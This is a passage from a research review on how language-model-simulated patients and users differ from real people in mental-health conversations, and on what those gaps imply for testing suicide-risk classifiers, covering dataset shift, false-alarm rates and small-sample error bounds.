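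In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero in the simulation. Someone who used these simulated people to check whether a screening tool treats racial groups equally might wrongly conclude that there was no disparity.

Individual responses showed little sign of any of this. Of those that reached the threshold, 97.3% satisfied a diagnostic rule that requires low mood or loss of interest, compared with about 90% if the models had combined their usual answers at random.

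Some of the inflation may come from the comparison itself. Most of the survey participants answered an interviewer, which can make people less willing to admit symptoms. People who complete a depression questionnaire at a clinic also tend to score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that about half of the overall excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary care patients.

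In Keough, two responses to the same persona fell into different severity categories about a third of the time, but their scores differed by less than two points on average, and many were close to the boundary between mild and moderate depression. Each persona was a single fixed description, so the design could not test whether simulated people vary less than real ones. Keough doesn't claim that they do, and withdrew an earlier result about low variety. The evidence that simulated people vary less comes from the studies that matched totals or repeated known cases.

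### Interviews and real symptom profiles

A simulated patient who ticks every box on a questionnaire might still answer differently in an interview. *The Average Patient* tested this by having seven models play patients in an interview with one fixed question about each PHQ-9 symptom. Another model then filled in the questionnaire from the transcript. When the persona specified only a severity, at least 97.5% of the patients appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. Five graduate students without clinical training read 14 of these interviews and found all eight symptoms in every one, so the uniformity did not come only from the rating model.

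Simulated patients who have nearly every symptom are a poor test of an assessment agent, software that interviews people and judges their symptoms. The researchers treated their interviewer and rater as one such agent, but testing it on these patients could not have shown whether it recognized when a symptom was absent. A program that ignored the conversation and reported every symptom would have scored almost perfectly.

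As a remedy, they gave each simulated patient the answers of a real survey participant as private background, so the model had to put the symptoms into words but no longer had to choose them. These patients lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, so the program that always said yes would have been right 81% of the time. The agent was now right about whether a symptom was present 96 to 98% of the time.

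The same agent also placed 42 to 61% of patients in the correct severity category when they had a real profile, compared with 20 to 26% when they had only a severity label. It scored worse with the labels because patients who were supposed to be mildly or moderately depressed described more severe depression.

Profiles built from real answers restored half to two thirds of the variety in those answers. Much of the loss came from exaggeration. When a profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", human raters thought it was more frequent 75% of the time. Where privacy rules prevent using real answers, a statistical model fitted to them can generate artificial profiles. These restored a similar amount of variety but don't fully preserve which symptoms tend to occur together. Adding random changes to a model's answers is worse because the variety it creates has almost none of the real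 pattern.

Simulated patients with the right symptoms can still disclose them too readily. With four of the five models that received real profiles, the interview revealed suicidal thoughts in every patient who was supposed to have them and in nobody else. A content filter blocked many of the fifth model's answers. The survey can't supply realistic denials, because it records participants who hid suicidal thoughts as having none.

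Similarity among simulated patients can also distort what a classifier learns. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on simulated questionnaires to predict, from the other eight answers, whether someone would report thoughts of death or self-harm. Among real people who scored 15 to 19 on those eight questions, it predicted that 73% would report such thoughts, but 38.5% did. Among those who scored 5 to 9, it predicted 0.4%, but 6.3% did. Adjusting the predictions with data from 1,000 real people largely corrected them. The model used questionnaire answers, so these results may not apply to safety classifiers, which read messages.

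### From questionnaires to conversation

There is some evidence that simulated patients resemble one another in their writing as well as in their questionnaire answers. Haase and colleagues had other models read only what the simulated patients had written about their eating and fill in the questionnaire on their behalf. The average score was 5.15, almost identical to the 5.20 that the simulated patients gave themselves, so the exaggeration was already in the writing. The interviews in *The Average Patient* provide similar evidence, with some confirmation from human readers.

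However, a model's questionnaire answers are not always a good guide to its behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about their habits, such as how cautious they are, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the self-reports and the ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it as much more guarded. The models were describing themselves, not playing patients, so the result is a reason for caution about the patient studies but not direct evidence against them.

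*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) adds that a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior may agree simply because both are in the same conversation. A model that has just answered "nearly every day" to a question about insomnia can read that answer before it describes the patient's sleep. To test whether the persona itself shapes the dialogue, developers should collect the questionnaire and the conversation in separate sessions.

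A depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 asks everyone about the same symptoms, but someone chatting about a breakup may never mention sleep or appetite. Two users with different PHQ-9 answers can therefore send the same messages. Users can also give identical answers but write very differently, with one making jokes and another asking for help. Questionnaires don't measure the length, tone or pace of a conversation, or what a person brings up without being asked.

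## How simulated users behave in conversation

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated patients write and how their mood changes in conversations about depression. It also measured how soon they start to feel better, which a questionnaire can't show.

### Sixteen messages from a depressed patient

The researchers began with 1,398 conversations between people. For each one, they had a profile of the person seeking help, which a language model had extracted from the conversation. Seven language models then played these people, while another model played the counselor. The researchers ran each of the seven in two existing systems for simulating patients, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, for a total of 14 combinations. Patient-Ψ describes the patient's beliefs, emotions and behavior in the terms of cognitive behavioral therapy. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback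 into rules and checks each reply against them. No simulated conversation had more than 16 patient messages.

| | People | Simulated patients (range of 14 averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Vocabulary score | 66 | 58 to 118 |
| Standard deviation of vocabulary score | 24 | 7 to 10 |
| Depression markers per 1,000 tokens | 23.6 | 5.6 to 22.3 |
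| Messages with at least one marker | 34% | 50 to 93% |

The vocabulary score is roughly how many words a person uses before repetition brings the share of different words down to 72%. Depression markers are absolutist words such as "always" and "never", words associated with low mood, and hesitations. More of the simulated messages contain a marker, largely because they are so long, but they contain fewer markers relative to their length than people's messages do.

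Another model sorted the patients' messages by stage of therapy. In the "problem" stage, patients are stuck and describe distress without much insight. In "transition" they begin to reflect, and in "change" they reach a new understanding or start making plans. At every point in the first 16 messages, over 40% of the real people were in the problem stage, whereas simulated patients were leaving it by about their third message.

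The simulated patients' mood followed a similar course, mostly negative at first but rapidly becoming positive by the fourth message. At any point, 30 to 50% of the real people wrote something emotionally neutral, which simulated patients hardly ever did after their first message. These findings held when the researchers regenerated all the conversations, and when they used a different model as the counselor.

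The human conversations in PSI-Bench are partly acted and partly crowd-sourced. Of the 1,398 conversations, 923 are chats in which one crowd worker sought support from another. The rest are transcripts of counseling sessions, including YouTube videos and demonstrations of motivational interviewing. PSI-Bench therefore mostly measures how language models differ from people playing a role. Some of the difference in length and hesitations may also come from comparing typed text with speech. The difference in pace could be larger with real patients, because a video that demonstrates a technique usually shows it working.

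Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that sounded more like a real patient. Their majority choice agreed with PSI-Bench's ranking 92% of the time. They described the less realistic patients as too polished and too good at explaining themselves. However, the two patients in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, and the professionals read only the first three patient messages. Their agreement supports the findings on style but is little evidence of how realistic the patients are later in the conversation.

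Larger models were not reliably better. One of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, came closest to the human conversations, and gpt-oss-120b came last.

### Newer models argue, but mostly about facts

None of PSI-Bench's seven models is recent, and some newer ones are much less agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, had several models write the user's next message, and compared each message with what the real user had written.

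| Share of replies that push back | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |

Whether GPT-6 Luna pushed back depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that another model judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

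Language models did all the labeling, and the judge of correctness came from the same family as Luna, so these percentages are approximate. Huang also didn't study simulated patients. But a model is likely to judge beliefs such as "everyone would be better off without me" false. If a simulated patient corrected such beliefs as Luna corrected the physics, the result would look like the rapid insight in PSI-Bench. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by giving a simulated patient a distorted belief and a counselor who accepts it.

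### Why simulated patients cooperate

Simulated patients may talk so freely and recover so fast because companies train chatbots to be helpful, and a chatbot told to play a user stays helpful. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and this one has the best evidence.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models play users who asked a quiz question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. Models the researchers had trained on real users' messages did so 6 to 9% of the time. This training worked better on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than on one already trained as an assistant.

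*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models before and after assistant training. In a travel-planning task, each user had a private list of preferences. People revealed about 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistant-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. When asked "how are you doing today?", one assistant-trained model replied that it wanted places with outdoor seating.

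Some of that difference arises because assistant-trained models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to detect. Assistant training also includes much besides helpfulness, and neither study simulated patients. Still, the difference is good evidence that something in assistant training makes simulated users volunteer too much information.

The evidence that safety training softens despair is much weaker. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025), in *Eeyore*, state that training models to be positive, supportive and safe limits how well they can imitate depressed speech, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, provide indirect support. They had models play 800 fictional characters, and the average score for staying in character fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Deceitful and manipulative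 traits were among the hardest to play. A patient who hides a suicide plan also has to deceive, but isn't a villain, so the result may not carry over to simulated patients. The scores also came from a language model.

Other findings fit this explanation poorly. Simulated patients exaggerate their symptoms on questionnaires, and in PSI-Bench they began more negative than people did. Safety training may do more to shorten the despair they express than to prevent it, but testing that would require comparing the same model with and without safety training.

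The persona may also lead simulated patients to disclose too much too early. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientAct* that many simulators put the patient's whole profile in the instructions, so the model can mention a childhood memory as easily as a bad night's sleep. In PSI-Bench, the profile came from the whole human conversation, so the model could read at the start what the person had taken many messages to say.

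PatientAct withholds sensitive items until the simulated patient trusts the therapist enough, and its patients seemed more realistic than those of earlier simulators. But it also changed the profiles and added rules for emotional reactions, so it is unclear how much the withholding helped. Hiding the profile from the model may not be necessary. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) let the model read everything but marked which facts to volunteer and which to hold back. Psychology experts found excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews, compared with 11 of 30 when the model received only the raw case, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

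Models sometimes reveal information that isn't in the persona. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) suggests that facts the described user could not know may leak into a simulation and make the user unnaturally cooperative, but this is still conjecture when applied to conversations. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown, it corrected its own character less often but disputed the assistant's mistaken challenges about as much as before.

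Finally, the simulated patient may recover because the chatbot playing the counselor keeps prompting it to. Simulated users seem easy to lead. When Naous and colleagues had an assistant fail to answer a question and suggest another topic, GPT-4o playing the user kept to the original question 71% of the time, while the models trained on real users did so about 94% of the time. But Hoang and colleagues replaced one counselor model with another, never with a human, so they can't say how much of the rapid recovery the counselor caused. Oversharing doesn't depend on an AI counselor, since the experts who noticed it in Mohammadi's study conducted the interviews themselves.

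### What simulated users leave out

Some behaviors are missing because models avoid them, and others because nobody has asked for them.

| Behavior | Do simulated users show it? |
|---|---|
| Denial and partial disclosure | Mainly when instructed, and not reliably |
| Private codes | Not tested |
| Fragments and misspellings | Fragments rarely; misspellings depend on the model |
| Silence and leaving | Rarely, unless instructed |
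| Hostility | They disagree readily, but show anger mainly when instructed |
| Testing the system | Only as an instructed attack |
| Change over weeks | Not tested |
| Mixed languages | Not tested |

**Denial and partial disclosure.** *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that developers usually make simulated patients cooperative and truthful, and it adds concealment and exaggeration to its own. A practice tool in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) includes Katrina, a 24-year-old who plays down her thoughts of self-harm and opens up gradually if the student is empathetic. She doesn't represent the many people with suicidal thoughts who tell nobody. Models also don't reliably follow instructions about disclosure, as VERA-MH's personas showed.

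**Private codes.** To reproduce the Ash user's code of shapes and colors, a simulated user would have to invent a code, explain it once and rely on it later. No simulated user in these studies does this. The nearest evidence is in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), where 54.8% of chatbots' harmful replies came early in a crisis, when the simulated user was still expressing distress indirectly. Such hints differ from a private code because a careful reader can understand them without an earlier explanation.

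**Fragments and misspellings**
In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers with the same requests. Short messages made up 29% of the people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's. Asking models to be brief and make typos doesn't help much. When Naous and colleagues tried this, an AI-text detector still rated the models' messages as almost certainly machine-written.

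Simulated users may be easier to get to misspell words than to write in fragments. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic grammar checker on real and simulated conversations. The error rate was 9.2 for real users, between 2 and 3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3, and 9.9 for GPT-5.2 with a generic persona. GPT-5.2's simulated users were otherwise not very lifelike. They wrote 659 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users.

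Real users often stop replying without explanation. Naous and colleagues scored how well simulators predicted when the real user had left, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Models prompted to play users scored between 1 and 15, although their instructions allowed them to end the conversation. The best model trained on real user data scored 64. PatientAct's developers gave its simulated patients the ability to go quiet or change the subject. But even with a perfect simulator, a transcript that only alternates messages can't show a six-hour gap before a reply.

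**Hostility.** The people in Zhou's study used more accusatory language than the simulators, which tended to redirect politely. Those people were also role-playing, and a customer with a real missing refund might be angrier. Simulated clients can be made difficult. *CARE-Bench* (2025) tells some to meet suggestions with "stubborn refutation", and *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a model to resist. Huang's results show that newer models disagree without being told to, but they do this by correcting the chatbot's facts, which is different from expressing anger.

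**Testing the system.** A person may ask whether the chatbot reports conversations, or drop a hint to see how it responds, before deciding what to reveal. SIM-VAIL's simulated users probe chatbots for weaknesses because they are instructed to. None of these studies measures how often simulated users test a chatbot out of caution, or compares them with real users who do.

PSI-Bench conversations stop at 16 messages, so they can't show how a simulated patient changes over weeks. Eeyore's developers added a counseling history to 453 of their 3,042 training conversations, but they created these histories by cutting long conversations into sessions and summarizing the earlier ones. Kang and colleagues note that most of the dialogue used to train models is short, and they are experimenting with simulated diaries.

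**Mixed languages.** PSI-Bench and Kang's study used only English, and Mohammadi and colleagues conducted their interviews in Persian. None of these studies examined people who switch languages mid-conversation. Even within English, groups of users differ. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for all human participants and 18.8% for simulated users.

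### Why clinicians still find them realistic

Clinicians often rate simulated patients highly. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three clinical psychologists read 46 psychiatric interviews between a simulated patient and an AI doctor. They rated the conversations 4.65 out of 5 for realism and the patients' profiles 4.85. In Mohammadi's study, the experts did the questioning themselves and rated the improved version of the patient 4.50 for authenticity, compared with 3.47 for a model that had only the raw case.

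These ratings deserve some weight, particularly Mohammadi's, because an interviewer can ask unexpected questions. They also show that oversharing isn't inevitable. DIPSY prevents it by first identifying which part of the hidden profile the doctor has asked about, then giving only that part to the model that writes the reply. If the question matches nothing in the profile, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the symptom.

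DIPSY's patients don't withhold anything when asked the right question. This suits DIPSY's purpose of testing whether an AI doctor asks good questions, but it makes the patients much less useful for studying denial. Mohammadi's patients may also be unusually easy to diagnose. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews, each at most 16 exchanges long. The researchers say their study does not establish that these patients are equivalent to real ones.

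As with VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL, the raters had no transcripts from real patients for comparison, and clinicians may be wrong about what is realistic. For example, some of VERA-MH's clinicians objected to repetition, but some repetition is normal. In the human conversations analyzed in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a third of users' messages only repeated information they had already given, though those users were completing tasks, not discussing their feelings, and may have repeated themselves differently.

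### How plausible transcripts add up to an implausible set

A rater who reads one conversation judges whether a real person could have written the user's messages. Suppose that, of 100 real users, 40 stay stuck, 30 feel a little better and 30 leave halfway through. A simulator could pass this test every time even if all 100 of its users feel a little better and none stay stuck or leave.

PSI-Bench found less variation in vocabulary among simulated patients than among real people. With Llama 3.1 8B in Patient-Ψ, the simulated patients' vocabulary scores averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 7, so most conversations scored between about 44 and 72. People averaged 66 with a standard deviation of 24, so many of them scored well outside that range, which almost none of the simulated patients did. A clinician would have no reason to object to the vocabulary of any one simulated conversation,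 because scores in that range are ordinary for people.

Judging conversations one at a time can favor simulated users who all sound alike. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which judges who compared a person with a GPT model picked the model as the human 70% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked the model about 50% of the time, so these judges could see a difference but mislabeled which was which. Real people are sometimes odd, curt or confusing, so a model that always writes the most typical human reply will look more human than they do.

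Comparing whole sets of messages avoids this problem. *MindEval* (2025) compared simulated patients' messages with those of ten psychologists playing the same patients. When the model was given a detailed profile and instructions on writing style, its messages were close to the psychologists' on average and similarly varied. Without these, its messages could be more varied but were less realistic, so variety alone does not show that a simulation is realistic. Here too, the comparison included no messages from real patients.

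## What unrepresentative data does to a classifier

If simulated conversations include too many suicidal users, a developer can correct for that with simple arithmetic. But if they leave out a certain kind of suicidal user entirely, no calculation on the same data will show how well the classifier recognizes such users.

### Four kinds of shift

Let x be a user's message and the conversation before it, and let y be the correct label, risky or safe. P describes how often each pair of x and y occurs in the simulated data, and Q describes how often it occurs in real use. P(y | x) is the probability of label y given x in the simulated data.

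Real users may express the same risk in different words. A simulated patient writes, "Lately I've been having thoughts of ending my life," where a real one writes, "cant do this anymore". The mix of texts changes, but the right label for any particular text does not:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

Researchers use the term covariate shift when the texts a classifier is trained on differ from the texts it is used on. This can lead to errors because classifiers are most accurate on texts like those in their training data. A classifier trained on messages like those in PSI-Bench, where simulated patients averaged 64 words or more per message, may therefore be less accurate on a message of four words.

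Risk may also be rarer in use than in the simulation, even if risky messages look the same in both and so do safe ones. This is label shift:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

In concept shift, the same text should get a different label:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)

A request for help with a short story about an overdose is safe under MindGuard's definition of risk but not under Anthropic's. A classifier trained on one definition and used under the other makes errors, however realistic the conversations are. Timing can also change the label, since a suicide attempt ten years ago may or may not count as a present risk. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test of crisis detection, therefore includes labels for time.

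Finally, some texts that occur in use may have no counterpart in the simulated data:

Q(x) > 0 where P(x) = 0

The Ash user's private code of shapes and colors is probably an example of support mismatch, where "support" means the range of texts that can occur.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives equivalent formulas for covariate, label and concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that label shift and covariate shift can overlap, because adding more risky users also changes the mix of texts. Simulated and real conversations probably differ in all these ways at once, but it helps to separate the types of shift because they need different remedies.

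### Rare risk and false alarms

At the setting that caught 90% of unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and prevalence p, the positive predictive value is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 messages, keeping s at 0.9 and f at 0.031.

| Unsafe messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
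|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8%, as in MindGuard's training data | 3,402 | 193 | 95% |
| 3.7%, as in MindGuard's test set | 333 | 299 | 53% |
| 1% | 90 | 307 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 310 | 3% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Someone who tested it only on data like its training set would expect nearly every alarm to be real, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 34 of every 35 alarms would be false.

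To use the formula for a real chatbot, a developer needs the prevalence on that chatbot, and published figures vary with what researchers count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company's better-known figure, 0.15%, is a share of weekly users, not messages. OpenAI warns that both estimates may change materially, but *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still cited the 0.15% figure in November 2026.

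Rates are much higher on apps built for mental health. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of Ash conversations. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) surveyed users of a chatbot called Sona with the PHQ-9. In one group of 624 adults, 13% reported thoughts of death or self-harm. In a second group of 650 adults, chosen for having at least mild symptoms, 20.5% did. Over the next 30 days, the second group's conversations triggered only 50 suicide alerts.

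The measured share of conversations about mental health also depends on how they are defined. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, analyzed 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They classed 0.21% as being about mental health when they required a real person explicitly seeking help, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. Neither figure measures how many conversations involved a crisis.

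The prevalence and the error rates also have to refer to the same unit, either messages or conversations. In MindGuard's test set, 3.7% of messages are unsafe, but 25.4% of conversations contain an unsafe message. If each safe message has a 3.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a safe conversation with 17 user messages has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors usually cluster in certain conversations, so the true figure is probably lower. Using Ash's prevalence (1% of conversations) in the formula with MindGuard's false-alarm rate (3.1% of safe messages) would therefore not predict how MindGuard would perform on Ash.

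The bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for a general chatbot. MindGuard's 3.1% false positive rate comes from therapy conversations, in which even the safe messages are often about distress. Most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with mental health, and a classifier should rarely flag them by mistake. If the false positive rate on ordinary traffic were 0.1%, the positive predictive value at OpenAI's prevalence of 0.05% of messages would be 31%. A developer therefore has to measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic too.

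Whether many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A phone call from a clinician is a greater burden on the user than a helpline banner, and Farinhas and colleagues argue that needless escalation can make people less willing to disclose. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In September 2025, clinicians at Ash checked 276 conversations that the safety classifier had not flagged but the LLM judge had, at least once in four runs. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. The clinicians could not keep up, so Stamatis and colleagues required three flags out of four for the next batch.

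*Shift Happens* (2021) describes a standard correction for label shift. If a classifier gives calibrated probabilities, Bayes' theorem converts them from the old prevalence to the new one. Suppose the classifier trained on data with 37.8% unsafe messages and gives a message a 90% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds fall to about 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance. The developer can then see how likely a flagged message is to be unsafe, though the classifier is no better at separating safe messages from unsafe ones. The correction works only if safe and unsafe messages each look the same in the new setting as they did in the training data.

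### Risk that the simulation leaves out

Suppose a share m of real risk takes a form that never appears in the simulated data. The classifier catches a share s₁ of the familiar forms and s₀ of the missing one. Its real sensitivity is

(1 − m)·s₁ + m·s₀

If m is 0.3, s₁ is 0.9 and s₀ is 0.4, the overall sensitivity is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. Out of 1,000 risky messages, the classifier misses 250, and 180 of those are in the missing form. A simulated test contains only the familiar forms, so the developer would still measure a sensitivity of 0.9 and expect 100 misses.

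These values are invented, and nobody knows m for any real chatbot. The simulated test measures only s₁. Its result would be the same whether the classifier caught none of the cases in the missing form, which would make its real sensitivity 0.63, or all of them, which would make it 0.93.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss by omitting one ordinary behavior. Many people who receive a crisis number don't use it, so a user who discloses suicidal thoughts may well refuse help. Nepal and colleagues knew of no earlier evaluation of what chatbots do after such a refusal. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help up to ten times.

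The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their first replies, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01, so Claude nearly always stopped after the first. In all five product lines with two versions in the study, the newer version stopped sooner. An evaluation that ended with the first reply would have given all 17 chatbots almost the same score.

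The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the user had changed the subject. Stopping sooner isn't always worse, and Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Their script also omits the ways real people soften, explain or reverse their refusals. The study concerns chatbots' replies, but a classifier's test data can omit the same behavior. The message "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" is harmless or worrying depending on what came before it.

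Conversation length may also matter. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. *DistressBench* has 419 conversations with more than one user message, and 416 of them have exactly three, so it can't reveal a failure that begins at the fortieth message.

According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a user may show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and, in another, make a related request that looks benign by itself. The company now has a model write short, temporary notes about such signs so that ChatGPT can consider them later. In OpenAI's own tests, this improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time would have little chance of catching these cases,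 and training data made of separate conversations contains no examples of them.

Using real data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Slingshot trained Ash's safety classifier on real usage, but the classifier still missed messages in a user's private code, which may never have occurred before.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

When simulated data contains too few examples of one kind of message, a developer can give those examples more weight. The usual weight for a text x is Q(x)/P(x), its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the simulated data. If indirect hints make up 30% of real risky messages and 10% of simulated ones, each simulated hint gets a weight of three.

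Medical researchers have shown that this kind of adjustment works well under the right conditions. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. They drew samples with one to four unaffected patients for every patient with a clot. The positive predictive value of a common blood test was 0.30 in both the full group and the samples, whatever the ratio. Researchers who know how many unaffected patients they left out can correct for the artificial proportions by giving more weight to those they kept. Everyone in the samples also came from the group of patients who would normally have the test.

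Weighting can't correct for a behavior that is missing from the simulated data, because there are no examples to weight. If private codes make up 1% of real risk and none of the simulated data, the formula divides by zero, and any weight applied to zero examples still gives zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the relationship between text and label is undefined outside the support of the training data, so the expected difference between that relationship and the real one can't be estimated.

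Generating more conversations from the same personas can make matters worse because it narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. If a behavior is present but very rare in the data, reweighting is possible but unreliable. When two examples are each given fifty times their original weight, the result depends almost entirely on whether those two are typical.

Reweighting also requires an estimate of Q(x), which has to come from real conversations. It doesn't change the labels, so it can't fix concept shift. Fixing that requires relabeling the data under the definition that will apply in use.

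### Clear cases and healthy controls

Medicine had a version of this problem decades ago, when diagnostic tests that had looked excellent in early studies proved worthless in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of such studies in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). They found that a test could score falsely high if the study did not include a broad enough spectrum of both sick and well patients. Researchers now call this spectrum bias.

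Unrepresentative data often comes from recruiting sick and healthy people separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the typical result as "the sickest of the sick" against the "healthiest of the healthy", which leaves out the people in between, for whom a doctor needs the test. Advanced disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy volunteers rarely have another illness that looks similar, which lowers the false positive rate.

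In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect across 184 studies. Those that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity has odds of 9 to 1 in people with the disease. If the false positive rate stays the same, dividing the odds ratio by three lowers those odds to 3 to 1, or 75% sensitivity.

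The bias hardly affects some tests. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies with separate control groups, the test's overall performance hardly changed, although the five remaining studies were consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 59% to 92%. The bias seems more serious in cancer screening. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* calls it central to the gap between how blood tests and similar markers perform in early studies and in use. People who come for screening have no symptoms yet, unlike the diagnosed patients in those studies.

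Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations that four clinical experts had labeled. It flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing, active suicidal thoughts and only two of 309 "strict negatives", which contained neither a confirmed ongoing crisis nor any signal that would justify an alert. The comparison therefore left out the conversations in between, where the classifier would probably make most of its mistakes.

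MindGuard's test set is better in this respect. Many of its safe messages come from patients with serious problems, which makes them harder to distinguish from suicidal patients' messages than everyday questions would be. However, the psychologists still decided what high and low risk would look like.

### How little a small test can rule out

Sensitivity depends only on the unsafe messages, and MindGuard's test set has about 42. If a classifier catches 38 of them, its true sensitivity on such messages could be anywhere from 77% to 97%. Even that range is too narrow, because the messages come from 17 conversations. Messages from the same patient tend to be similar, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the others.

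The threshold also depends on the test messages. Farinhas and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe messages, which is a fair way to compare classifiers, but a developer has to choose a threshold before release. If real users write less explicitly than the psychologists did, the threshold that caught 90% of the psychologists' unsafe messages will catch a smaller share of real users' unsafe messages.

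A test with no failures still has a margin of error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For the 58 conversations that Sona's classifier caught, the limit is about 5%.

The rule can mislead when it is applied to all conversations instead of only those that involve risk. Clinicians read 600 random Ash conversations and found no case where Ash failed to give crisis resources to a user at risk. Stamatis and colleagues correctly conclude that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations (1%) involved any risk, so an overall failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in half of the conversations that did. The evidence for those conversations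 is that Ash gave crisis resources in all six.

A developer would need to test a classifier on about 300 risky conversations, with no misses, to show that it misses no more than 1% of them. If risky conversations were as rare as they are on Ash, clinicians would have to read around 30,000 random conversations to find that many. A simulator can produce 300 with little effort, which is much of its appeal, but the 1% limit would then apply only to conversations from that simulator.

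### Learning the simulator's habits

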